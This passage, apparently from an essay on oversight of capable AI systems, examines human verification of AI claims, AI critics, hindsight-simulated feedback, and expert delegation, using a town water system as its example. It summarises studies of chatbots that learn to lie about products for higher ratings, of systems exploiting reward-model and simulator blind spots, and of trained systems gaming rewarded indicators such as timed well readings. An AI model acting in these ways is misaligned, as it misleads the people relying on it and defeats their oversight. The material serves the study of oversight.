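Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this is reliable. In computer science, an *interactive proof* is a procedure in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the replies. The usual theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues replace this verifier with a person who makes mistakes and has limited time and attention.

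Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. An organiser can check whether a speaker is booked in two rooms at once by comparing two entries. One conflict is enough to reject the claim, but a single check that finds none is only weak evidence for it. If there are 200 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser would have to check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A good critic could reduce this to one check by pointing to the conflict. But there may still be a conflict when the critic reports none, so Zhang and colleagues combine questions that follow up suspicions with checks that the organiser draws at random from the full list.

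Their two error bounds use three numbers. Let q be the highest probability that a properly performed check passes a false claim, c the lowest probability that the person performs a check properly, and a the lowest probability that the AI system gives an adequate reply when the claim is true. If these are the same in every round and the person accepts a claim only after n successful checks, then

P(accept a false claim) ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

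P(accept a true claim) ≥ (ac)ⁿ

The first bound holds however convincing the system's answers are, because it depends on the checks. Both expressions shrink as n grows, because each added check makes a false claim less likely to get through but also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

The table assumes that each check catches half of all false claims when done properly, and that the system always replies adequately. The person does as many checks as it takes to bring the first bound below 5%.

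| Checks performed properly | Checks needed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 98% | 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |

Someone who gets one check in ten wrong can still reject false claims, but may also reject almost half of the true ones. A town that wanted residents to check the system's claims would therefore have to make the checks very easy.

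The argument for dividing the work is that smaller checks are easier. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person checks the product of two large tables of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication would let through up to 6.2% of false claims, because the person might make mistakes. Five quick random tests requiring the same total effort would let through at most 3.3% and accept at least 91% of true claims. But these results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would also meet both of their targets.

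Results with real people have been less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. The theory also applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, such as "the well's licence allows two weeks", and not to judgements such as "this plan is good for the town". It also requires someone to know how likely each check is to catch an error. Finally, a plan can pass every check if none of them covers its real fault.

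### Which harms the critic looks for

Critique could help affected people most by showing them outcomes they would otherwise miss. A critic with access to the meters could warn farmers that their wells will run dry, add up a small overcharge across all the bills, or describe a cheaper schedule that the system never tried. Residents could evaluate each of these without understanding the pumping strategy. If someone had told the people of Antofagasta in 1958 how much arsenic was in their new water supply and what it does to the body, they could have judged the supply with little need for a debate.

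An AI critic can't reveal what nobody has measured. If a solvent went undetected, even two skilled debaters could raise only general suspicions, so the town would still need a resident who smells paint to report it.

An AI critic also needs information about what would count as a harm. A capable critic of the bentonite trial in Cumbria might have found fault with the doses or the number of plots and missed the farmers' objection to the fences. In the debate experiments, the researchers decided in advance what made an answer right, but a town has to find out from its residents what makes a plan good for them. Residents who bake bread at four in the morning will give a different answer from those who water gardens at night.

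Suppose half of all bad plans breach a chemical limit and the other half cut the pressure at hours when particular people depend on it. A critic trained on regulators' reports might catch 90% of the chemical breaches and none of the pressure problems. It would catch 45% of bad plans overall, but a developer who tested it only on chemical breaches would believe it caught 90%. Residents would be worse off than before if they took the critic's silence as approval and stopped asking about the hours that mattered to them.

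They can avoid this by asking the questions themselves. A baker doesn't need to understand the plan to ask what the water pressure will be in her street at four in the morning. The critic can find the relevant page, an opposing system can dispute the critic's reading, and the baker can decide whether she could work with that pressure. This lets people use AI for the search while still deciding for themselves what is acceptable, but it works only for those who know that a plan exists and have time to ask about it. Who runs the critic also matters, because if the water company trains it, pays for it and decides which records it may see, residents will hear only the objections that the company is prepared to answer.

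## Whether people can judge by outcomes instead

Residents who hear an AI critic's arguments about what a pumping plan will do still have to weigh those arguments. They could instead wait and see what the plan does. Even a resident who doesn't understand the plan can say a year later whether she had water. *Hindsight feedback* is feedback that a person gives after seeing the outcome of an action, real or simulated.

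If residents wait for the real outcome, nobody has to predict it, but they have to live through it before they can judge it. Simulating the outcome takes seconds and hurts no one, but somebody has to build the simulation, and residents' reactions to it are informative about the real outcome only if the simulation predicts it reasonably well.

### Why hindsight removes a reason to oversell

When people rate an AI adviser at the end of a conversation, their rating depends partly on how they expect things to turn out, and the adviser helped to form that expectation. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing people a simulated outcome before they give their rating.

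Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let s be the state of the world and U(s) the benefit that the person gets from what she does next. Then

foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the simulator's model of the world

For both the foresight and hindsight values, the conversation can influence what the person does next. For the foresight value, it also influences how good she expects the result to be, so an adviser can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. The adviser can't raise the hindsight value this way, as long as the simulator never receives the conversation.

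In the paper's main setting, a customer with one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing, −1 if she buys a product without the feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot tells her so, and she buys nothing and gets 0. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest has it, so she buys it expecting 1 and gets −1. The lie therefore rates higher than the truth when ratings are based on her expectations, but lower when they are based on the outcome.

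### What happened when people used the chatbots

Liang and colleagues trained small open models, using a larger language model to play the customers and simulate the outcomes. In one shopping experiment, training on immediate ratings raised the simulated customers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training on ratings given after the customers saw the simulated outcomes led to lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18).

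The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement for a product, asked a chatbot about the products' features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. To measure regret, the researchers recorded whether buyers chose to keep the product or return it.

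| Chatbot's training | Rating at once | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A shop that compared the two chatbots by customers' first ratings would have seen almost no difference and might have chosen the worse one. First ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the one trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). The lack of a significant correlation doesn't prove that those ratings were uninformative, but it fits the earlier example of the flattering water system, in which training removed the information from people's approval.

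This was an easy case for hindsight. The outcome was a simple product feature that the researchers could look up in a table, and participants learned it within minutes. The requirement wasn't their own, and they didn't spend their own money or live with the television. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture the consequences of long, complicated processes.

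The study also left out one kind of bad advice. People who bought nothing received no further information, and their true utility was 0 whether or not a suitable product existed. If a chatbot wrongly said that no television had 8K resolution, the customer would leave without learning of the mistake. This kind of hindsight discourages a system from overselling, but a water system that talked residents out of good plans could still get good ratings. To correct those ratings, someone would have to show residents what the rejected plans would have done.

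### Whether a simulator's mistakes are harmless

Simulators make mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes don't depend on what the AI tells people, so the AI has no incentive to distort them. To test how much accuracy matters, they also trained a chatbot with its own small model as the simulator. This simulator was less accurate, but true utility still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings without simulation.

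The argument shows that the AI can't improve the simulated outcome with words alone. The simulator's mistakes can still do harm, because the AI's advice changes what people do, and the simulator scores what they do. Suppose a town can choose among 1,000 plans for its water system, and 100 of them save money by skipping a treatment step that people need. The simulator predicts the resulting illness for 90 of these plans and misses it for ten. Those ten look best because they save money and have no predicted illness, so training that searches for the highest rating will settle on one of them. The town ends up with a harmful plan even though the simulator is wrong about only 1% of the plans and its mistakes don't depend on anything the AI said.

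*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes a similar problem with RLHF reward models. Developers often update the reward model during training to try to remove its blind spots. According to the paper, the usual training methods ignore how the system's outputs steer these updates, so the system exploits the blind spots and drifts from what people want. The paper proposes a penalty that corrects for this steering and reports that it works in a simple simulation. A hindsight simulator could have the same problem if a developer keeps updating it with data from the system's own actions.

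Keeping the simulator independent of the system is also harder for water than for televisions. A simulator can check whether a television meets a requirement against a table of features, without seeing the sales conversation. But to predict the effects of a pumping plan, the simulator needs a description of the plan, which the system itself wrote. If the description omits a well or assumes too much rain, the simulated outcome will look better than the real one.

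Whoever supplies the simulation decides which effects people see. A water company might simulate pressure and prices in town but not the water level in the farmers' wells. Residents could check part of the simulation by comparing its predictions for last year with the actual pressure and bills. If those predictions were accurate, residents would have some reason to trust the simulation, but they would still know little about what will happen to the aquifer in twenty years.

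### Twenty years before the evidence arrives

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings based on a long enough stretch of the future come close to ratings based on all of it. Their model gives later benefits less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each period. People who see the first n periods miss at most γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two actions. With a discount of 5% a year, people with five years of hindsight could miss up to 77% of that difference, and people with twenty years could miss up to 36%. It would take 59 years to bring the figure below 5%. A steeper discount would shorten the wait, but only by giving less weight to the late harms that hindsight is meant to reveal.

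Even when a late harm appears, it may be hard to recognise. Suppose a town of 50,000 averages five cases a year of some disease, and a contaminant raises this to ten after a delay of twenty years. The health department sounds an alarm in any year with ten or more cases. If cases occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The alarm goes off in about 54% of years in which the contaminant is causing illness and about 3% of other years. If the town had put the probability of harm at 10%, a single alarm would raise it to 65%, a far larger increase than the household's complaint produced in the first example.

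For the first twenty years, however, the alarm goes off in about 3% of years whether or not the contaminant is in the water, so it provides no information about the contaminant. The chance of at least one false alarm in that time is 48%, and the town may have learned to ignore the alarm by the time it becomes informative.

Counting cases over five years would make the alarm more reliable. An alarm set at 37 or more cases would go off in about 98% of five-year periods with the extra illness and 1.5% of those without it. But if each year's exposure causes five extra cases twenty years later, about 100 extra cases will still occur even if the town shuts off the source the day the first ones appear. Waiting five more years for better evidence would add another 25.

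Hindsight feedback can improve later decisions and so protect other towns, but it can't undo the first town's exposure. The town could limit the damage by trying a new treatment on only 500 people. Among them, it would expect one case every twenty years without the contaminant and one every ten years with it. The trial would have to run for a century to collect as much evidence as the whole town produces in a year.

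The alarm also doesn't show what caused the extra diagnoses. Among years when the contaminant had no effect, if a new screening test doubled the number of diagnoses in one out of every ten, the alarm would go off in about 8% of all these no-effect years instead of 3%. An alarm would then raise the probability of harm to only 42%.

A simulation could avoid the wait only if its designers already knew that the contaminant causes the disease and how much of it the plan would leave in the water. In that case, the town could set a limit on the contaminant without asking residents for feedback on a simulated illness.

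### Good results from bad decisions

People who judge by outcomes may also reward luck. Suppose the water system keeps the reservoir low, which saves the town $1 million a year but creates a 2% chance each year of a shortage costing $100 million. On average, the town loses $1 million a year. But 82% of towns that tried this would get through ten years without a shortage, and their residents would have good reason to be pleased. A developer who combined results from a hundred such towns would see the problem, but one who learned only from its own town's residents probably wouldn't.

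Großmann argues that a harmful outcome alone can't show that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time of the action, and he thinks alignment needs a similar standard, fixed in advance. He also points out that judging by consequences leaves it unclear how far ahead to look. If, in 2000, an AI system had invented the architecture behind today's language models, its action might have counted as aligned then and as misaligned decades later.

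Two papers from October 2026 address hindsight in training AI agents, though neither uses ratings from affected people. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) observes that feedback computed only after an action mixes what happened with whether the agent could have anticipated it. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses records of finished attempts to train a model to state beforehand what knowledge a task may require and what might go wrong. This method relies on verified rewards, so someone or something must be able to check whether each attempt succeeded.

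A town could apply the first paper's distinction without understanding the pumping strategy. It could require the system to publish a forecast before each change, such as the pressure in each street and the probability of a shortage, and residents could later compare the forecast with what happened. If the system repeatedly forecast good pressure and delivered poor pressure, residents would have a better reason to distrust it than one unlucky month. Checking whether a forecast 2% chance of a shortage was accurate would still take decades, or data from many towns.

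### Voters and the floods that did not happen

In elections, large numbers of people judge an agent partly by results. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using county-level data on votes, disaster damage and federal spending. It compared spending on relief after disasters with spending on preparedness, such as flood control.

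Voters rewarded relief spending. If the government raised it in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. That is about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and $15 in the long run. The $7 estimate is uncertain. Its standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

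Voters may reward relief but not preparedness because a family knows what a relief payment is worth but can't observe the damage a flood would have done without flood defences. The benefits of preparedness may also arrive after the president has left office, but Healy and Malhotra doubted that this was the main reason, because voters didn't reward even projects that began and ended within one term. They also found that voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, not to collective relief such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore have been rewarding the payment rather than judging how well the government had handled the disaster.

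Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters care only about relief, arguing that election results don't measure what people want. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% gave prevention priority over relief and 20% preferred relief. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. Ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures. The samples were not random, and people give up nothing by supporting prevention in a survey, though the ballot measures are harder to dismiss. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may hear less about prevention because relief follows an event already in the news.

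An experiment in flood-prone southern Malawi supports a related explanation. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood, randomly varying what each had done and whether it had worked. People preferred relief when they knew only what a candidate had tried to do. When they learned that preparedness had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. They also became more willing to reward preparedness after repeatedly seeing it succeed. Hartmann concludes that people prefer relief because they expect preparedness to fail, not because they don't want it.

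This is encouraging for simulated hindsight, because it suggests that people can reward a benefit when someone shows it to them, even if they would never have noticed it themselves. But in the experiment, the researcher stated that the preparedness had worked. A real town would have to estimate how much damage the flood would have done without it, and the politician who paid for the flood defences would want that estimate to be high.

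### When watching the action makes it worse

The cases so far suggest that people need more information about outcomes. The economist Andrea Prat argues that more information about the *action* can make things worse. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studies an expert who wants to appear capable to an employer.

One of the paper's examples can be adapted to a town that asks an expert whether a well is contaminated. The chance that it is contaminated is one half. Half of all experts are able, and nobody, including the expert, knows whether this one is. An able expert's test always detects contamination but gives a random result if the well is clean. A poor expert's test is always random. Able experts' tests therefore find contamination more often, so declaring contamination is a sign of ability.

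Suppose the town expects experts to follow their tests, and later learns whether the well was contaminated. If it was, the town will assign a probability of 2/3 that an expert who declared it contaminated is able, and 0 that one who declared it clean is. If the well was clean, the town will assign a probability of 1/2 in either case. Declaring contamination therefore never makes the expert look worse than declaring the well clean, and may make the expert look better. So the expert will ignore the test, declare every well contaminated, and be right half the time.

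If the town learns whether the expert's decision was right but not what the decision was, the expert does best by following the test and is right 5/8 of the time. The town also learns something about the expert's ability, which it can't do if every expert gives the same answer.

Hiding an expert's action helps only if one choice makes the expert look much more able than the other. Prat also finds that the more reliably people observe consequences, the more safely they can observe actions, because the fear of failure deters experts from bluffing. The risk is greatest when people see the action at once but its results take years. Prat's example is health system reform, and the water system's use of the aquifer is another. He suggests his model may help explain a 1992 finding that American pension funds, whose investors question managers about their strategies, did worse than mutual funds, whose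 investors mostly look at yearly returns.

Training an AI system on people's ratings can create a pressure similar to the one a career creates. If residents rate pumping decisions by how sensible they look, training will favour the decisions residents expect from a competent system, even when the system's measurements point to something better. AlphaGo's 37th move, for example, would have scored badly on such ratings.

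Keeping strategies secret would prevent residents from objecting in advance to a plan that will obviously drain the aquifer, and it would leave auditors with less to examine. But a developer can choose which feedback it uses for training, while Prat's employer can't choose which of its own opinions to use. The town could publish every plan and let residents veto it, while the developer trained the system only on ratings that residents gave after seeing the results. This would reduce the pressure to look sensible, though some would remain if the developer also trained the system to avoid vetoes.

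### Early indicators

When the final outcome takes too long to appear, people can judge by something that changes sooner, such as the concentration of a contaminant or the water level in a monitoring well. An early indicator can be much less accurate than the final outcome and still be more useful. Suppose a quick water test gives a warning in 60% of years when the water is harmful and 10% of years when it is safe. One warning raises the probability of harm from 10% to 40%, compared with 65% for the disease alarm, but the water test can give that warning in the first year, before anyone has been exposed for long.

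To know these rates, the town needs past cases with both the early reading and the eventual outcome, and a new kind of treatment may have no such cases. A guess can be badly wrong. At the US Air Force Academy, good early results went with worse later ones, so anyone who guessed that they predicted better ones would have been mistaken.

Goodhart's law also applies to early indicators once the system's rewards depend on them. Prat describes how American mutual funds had to reveal their holdings only every six months, so managers could rearrange them just before and after the date, which is called "window dressing". A water system could do something similar without intending to deceive anyone. The water level near a well rises when the pump rests, so if the hydrologist measures it on the first day of each quarter, training may favour schedules that rest the pump the day before. The hydrologist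 would then record an accurate but temporarily high level while the aquifer kept shrinking.

The same could happen to the quick water test. If training taught the system to avoid triggering the warning without making the water safer, the test might give a warning in only 15% of harmful years and 10% of safe ones. A warning would then raise the estimated probability of harm from 10% to just 14%.

Random inspection dates would prevent the trick with the pump, and measuring several wells would make it harder to improve one reading at the expense of the others. The town could also keep some indicators out of the system's training and use them only to check whether the others are still reliable. If readings in the rewarded wells kept improving while those in a separate well fell, the town would have a warning years before the farmers ran out of water. Someone would have to choose that well, keep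 its readings from the system and judge whether a fall was serious, which most residents couldn't do themselves.

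## Whether people can delegate judgement to trusted experts

A hydrologist could choose the separate well, keep its readings from the system and judge how serious a fall in the water level is. If residents leave all this to her, they have to judge the hydrologist instead of the pumping plan, which may be much easier. For example, a patient who could never diagnose her own illness may still know which of two doctors missed it last time.

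Suppose half of the people who offer to advise the town are good experts, who are right about 90% of plans, and half are poor ones, who are right about 50%. If residents pick a good expert with probability g, the advice they get is right with probability

P(right) = 0.9g + 0.5(1 − g)

Residents who choose an expert at random get the right answer 70% of the time. If they can recognise a good expert 80% of the time, this rises to 82%, although they still know nothing about pumps. But if something such as a poor expert's confident manner misleads them into choosing badly 80% of the time, it falls to 58%, which is worse than choosing at random.

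### Two experts who disagree

Suppose one hydrologist tells the town that the system's plan will ruin the aquifer, and another says the plan is safe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between them when he has no opinions about the subject that he would trust. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

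Residents usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support her conclusion. Goldman thinks they can still learn something from how two experts argue. If one hydrologist answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because well-coached witnesses give those too. Advanced AI weakens both signs, since either hydrologist could have an AI system write a plausible reply to any objection within seconds. Poor experts would then answer about as many objections as good ones. In an organised debate between AI systems, a judge can at least look up the evidence each side cites.

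The agreement of other experts is useful only under a condition that Goldman states with Bayes' rule. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, and expert Y does too. Y's agreement adds to the evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's blind followers agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so even a thousand of them provide no further evidence that he is right. A follower who agrees with him only 40% of the time provides none either, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Ten hydrologists who all relied on the water system's own logs, or all asked the same AI model, might provide little more evidence than one.

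Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about copied opinions holds in general. Even if it does, Goldman's condition is easier to meet than the example of the guru suggests. Suppose hydrologists are good or poor in the proportions above, and an engineer who has never studied aquifers has worked with many of them. She backs the good ones' conclusions 80% of the time and the poor ones' 20% of the time, whatever they conclude. Her backing is therefore evidence about the hydrologist, although she has no evidence of her own about the water. If 10% of plans are harmful, a hydrologist's warning raises the probability of harm to about 21%, and the engineer's backing raises it further, to about 34%.

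Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a profession certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts its members consider fundamental. A degree in hydrology is good evidence that somebody understands aquifers. A profession that certified experts in the behaviour of very capable AI systems would first need methods that work, and methods that worked on one system may fail on its successor.

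Interests are easier for residents to check, since they can ask who pays a hydrologist without knowing any hydrology. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The companies may have sponsored research on more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. This kind of evidence should remain available as AI advances, but it helps residents choose only if the experts' interests differ. If everyone who understands the water system has worked for its developer or hopes to, residents who discover this still have no disinterested expert to choose. Goldman also warns that experts' agreement is misleading when their whole field shares a bias.

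He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for everyone later. His example is a prediction that people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Most people can't check the calculation now, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the eclipse happens. Similarly, residents can't diagnose a broken pump, but they can see whether it works after the repair.

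A short record can be strong evidence. If an expert gets 16 of 20 yes-or-no predictions right, that result is about 47 times as likely if she is right 80% of the time as if she is guessing. If she correctly names the one faulty valve among 100, that single answer is 80 times as likely from someone with 80% accuracy as from someone guessing. But somebody has to record the failures too. Among 1,000 people who guess at ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get them all right, and a company could hire that person and advertise the perfect score.

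Track records remain useful for advanced AI where results come quickly. An expert who has correctly predicted next week's water pressure for years has given people some reason to trust her next weekly forecast, but much less reason to trust her judgement about the aquifer in 2046 or about a new system whose strategies differ from any she has seen.

### Criteria that anyone can apply

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that people with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to believe about science. She ranks expertise in eight steps, from laypeople to the leaders of a field, using public facts such as degrees, publications and prizes. Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and quoting people out of context. She also considers whether people answer their critics. For example, if someone claims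 there are no transitional fossils and simply repeats this after a palaeontologist describes a series leading to modern whales, a listener can see without knowing any biology that he hasn't responded. She says people should also check whether the trustworthy experts agree, and suspend judgement until those experts agree.

Anderson tested these criteria on climate change, using only information that a simple web search could find. Surveys had found that about 97% of actively publishing climate scientists accepted that human activity was warming the planet. Opponents had a petition with 31,072 signers, of whom only about 1,400 claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those 1,400, it found one active researcher.

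The criteria work less well for the water system. A leading hydrologist is close to a layperson in machine learning, and the reverse is true of a leading machine-learning researcher, so neither ranks highly on the whole question. Climate scientists also had decades to reach a consensus. The advice to suspend judgement until experts agree doesn't help the town decide whether to switch off a system that is already pumping.

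Anderson also acknowledges that many people who could apply the criteria don't. The share of Americans who thought people exaggerated the seriousness of global warming rose from 30% in 2006 to 48% in 2010. She describes an experiment in which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people fictional authors with strong academic credentials. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When authors with the same credentials called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

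If residents choose experts who already agree with them, delegation gives them little new information. Suppose residents who want low bills hire an expert because she says the cheap plan is safe. Her report that it is safe can't be evidence for them, because they would have hired someone else if she had disagreed.

### Fields that outsiders cannot test

Anderson's criteria assume that a field's publications, prizes and appointments go to the right people. In some fields, outsiders cannot check this. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a field a *cognitive island* if only experts in it can recognise other experts. A field is an island if it has no test that outsiders can interpret and no link to another field that has one.

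In Nguyen's terms, a field is an island if only people with expertise in it can recognise its experts. Axe-throwing is not an island, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Few people can judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so outsiders have reason to trust the profession and its licences. Particle physics has no such obvious test of its own, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are more likely to be islands, since someone with poor moral judgement may not recognise good advice.

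Some philosophers conclude that expert advice on an island is useless because the people who need it can't find it. Nguyen takes a milder view, that people with fairly good judgement can find advisers who improve it further, but people with bad judgement tend to choose advisers who make it worse. For example, a resident who believes that clear water is safe will trust an expert who measures clarity, and that expert will recommend colleagues who do the same. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and points out that it can trap even diligent, honest people.

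Residents can see whether water comes out of the tap, so much of the water system's work is not on an island. Its long-term management of the aquifer will eventually face a public test too, but for twenty years a good expert and a bad one may have equally good records. Nguyen suggests that high-end finance was similar before the mortgage crash. Its tests were so obscure that it worked like an island for a time, though it was not a perfect one.

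### Buying advice that the buyer cannot judge

Even a competent expert may not act in the town's interest. Economists study this problem in markets for *credence goods*, such as medical care, whose quality buyers often can't judge even afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses a slightly different definition, in which buyers learn whether the good worked but not whether they needed it. For example, a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether the mechanic had to replace the gearbox.

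The seller can cheat by doing too little to fix the problem (*undertreatment*), doing more than the problem needs (*overtreatment*), or billing for work they didn't do (*overcharging*). Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations.

They tested four possible remedies on 936 people, who played buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. Under *liability*, a seller had to supply enough quality to solve the buyer's problem. Under *verifiability*, buyers could see which quality they had received, so a seller had to charge the matching price. The researchers also varied whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before (reputation) and whether they could choose among several sellers (competition). The table gives the results without reputation or competition.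 Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| Rules | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Ruled out | 75% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Ruled out |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Overtreatment was rare, at 2% to 6%. In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability, because sellers could attract buyers by setting prices that earned the same profit on either quality, leaving no reason to undertreat. Only about 4% of their price offers did this. Even with neither rule in force, 27% of sellers supplied the right quality in every round.

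Reputation had little effect overall. With neither liability nor verifiability, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging. In the other conditions it mostly made no significant difference, though it seemed to reduce undertreatment when buyers could verify what they got. Competition lowered prices and raised the share who traded to 73% with neither liability nor verifiability and to 99% with liability alone, but it had no clear effect on undertreatment. Both reputation and competition increased overtreatment when buyers could verify what they got. A town that lets several hydrologists compete for its business may therefore pay less without getting better advice.

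This favours liability, but sellers in the experiment couldn't undertreat at all, whereas a real court punishes only the failures that somebody proves. Suppose a consultant saves $10,000 by skipping a test, and there is a 5% chance that anyone will prove he skipped it. A fine has to exceed $200,000 to deter him. If the fine would come 20 years later and he discounts the future by 5% a year, it has to exceed about $560,000, and by then he may have retired. The town could ask him for a deposit, though a large one would also discourage honest consultants.

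The buyers in the experiment also learned quickly whether their treatment had worked, and they reacted by trading less often after undertreatment (32% of rounds) than after sufficient quality (57%). Residents who must wait decades to find out whether advice about the aquifer was good can't discipline their advisers this way.

### Choosing ends and leaving the means to experts

Residents might not need to delegate everything. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not Paul Christiano, the AI researcher) argues that citizens should choose the aims of policy and leave experts and officials to work out the means. The town would decide that it wants safe water, low bills and wells that still work in fifty years, and the hydrologist would decide how to run the pumps. The wearer and the shoemaker in Dewey's example divide their work in much the same way.

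This arrangement gives residents authority over the subject they have the best claim to decide. Anderson likewise holds that scientists have no special expertise in the value judgements in their work, and that ordinary people may criticise scientific theories for leaving values out or including bad ones.

But experts also make value judgements when they choose means. Suppose a harmful pumping change would cost farmers 100 units, and a precaution costs 10. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm is above 10%, but an expert who gives the farmers' losses only half weight will take it only above 20%. If a monitoring well reading implies a probability of 15%, the two weightings lead to opposite decisions. Nobody disagrees about the facts, yet the dispute looks like a technical one about where to set an alarm.

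Residents could settle this question by telling the experts how much weight to give the farmers. They can't settle every such question in advance, because they won't know some exist until a plan raises them. When residents list their goals, they also rarely say how much of one they would give up for another. The hydrologist could bring back a few plans that differ in ways residents can judge, such as one that adds $4 a month to every bill and another that leaves 30 wells dry in 2046. She would still decide which plans to leave out. If farmers and townspeople each appointed someone to propose a plan, she would find it harder to leave out an option that mattered to one group.

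### Keeping a check on the experts

Affected people can choose their experts, dismiss them and decide how to pay them. Each of these powers can do harm if people use it to reward experts for giving good news.

Suppose the water is contaminated in 10% of years, independently, and residents dismiss any expert who reports contamination. An honest expert has about a 35% chance of keeping the job for ten years, while one who always calls the water safe will certainly keep it. If half the experts are honest at the start and the other half always call the water safe, about 26% of those who remain after ten years will be honest. Although no individual expert changed, the dismissals favoured experts who give reassuring reports, just as training on approval favoured flattery in the water system.

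A better reason to dismiss an expert is that she fails planted tests, like those Mitchell and colleagues suggest for people who oversee AI agents. A town clerk could add a harmless marker chemical to some of the expert's water samples and see whether she reports it. The clerk would need no knowledge of chemistry beyond how to follow a recipe.

The way experts are paid can also bias their advice. An expert who sells new filters has a financial reason to say the town needs them, so the town could pay one person a fixed fee for the diagnosis and buy the filters from someone else. It could also hire several experts who work separately. If five experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time. If all 10,000 residents delegate to just one of these experts, their vote will be unanimous but still right only 80% of the time.

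### When the experts are outrun too

An expert usually evaluates another expert by comparing the other's opinions with her own. Goldman distinguishes this from the novice's problem, because the novice has no opinions he can use for the comparison. If the water system's strategy exceeds the hydrologist's understanding, she becomes a novice about it too and has to rely on track records and interests, as the residents do when they judge her.

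An expert who doesn't understand an AI's strategy may still be useful because, like an auditor, she can recognise familiar harms that result from it. A groundwater expert, for example, can detect a falling water table years before the wells fail, and she knows which records to ask for.

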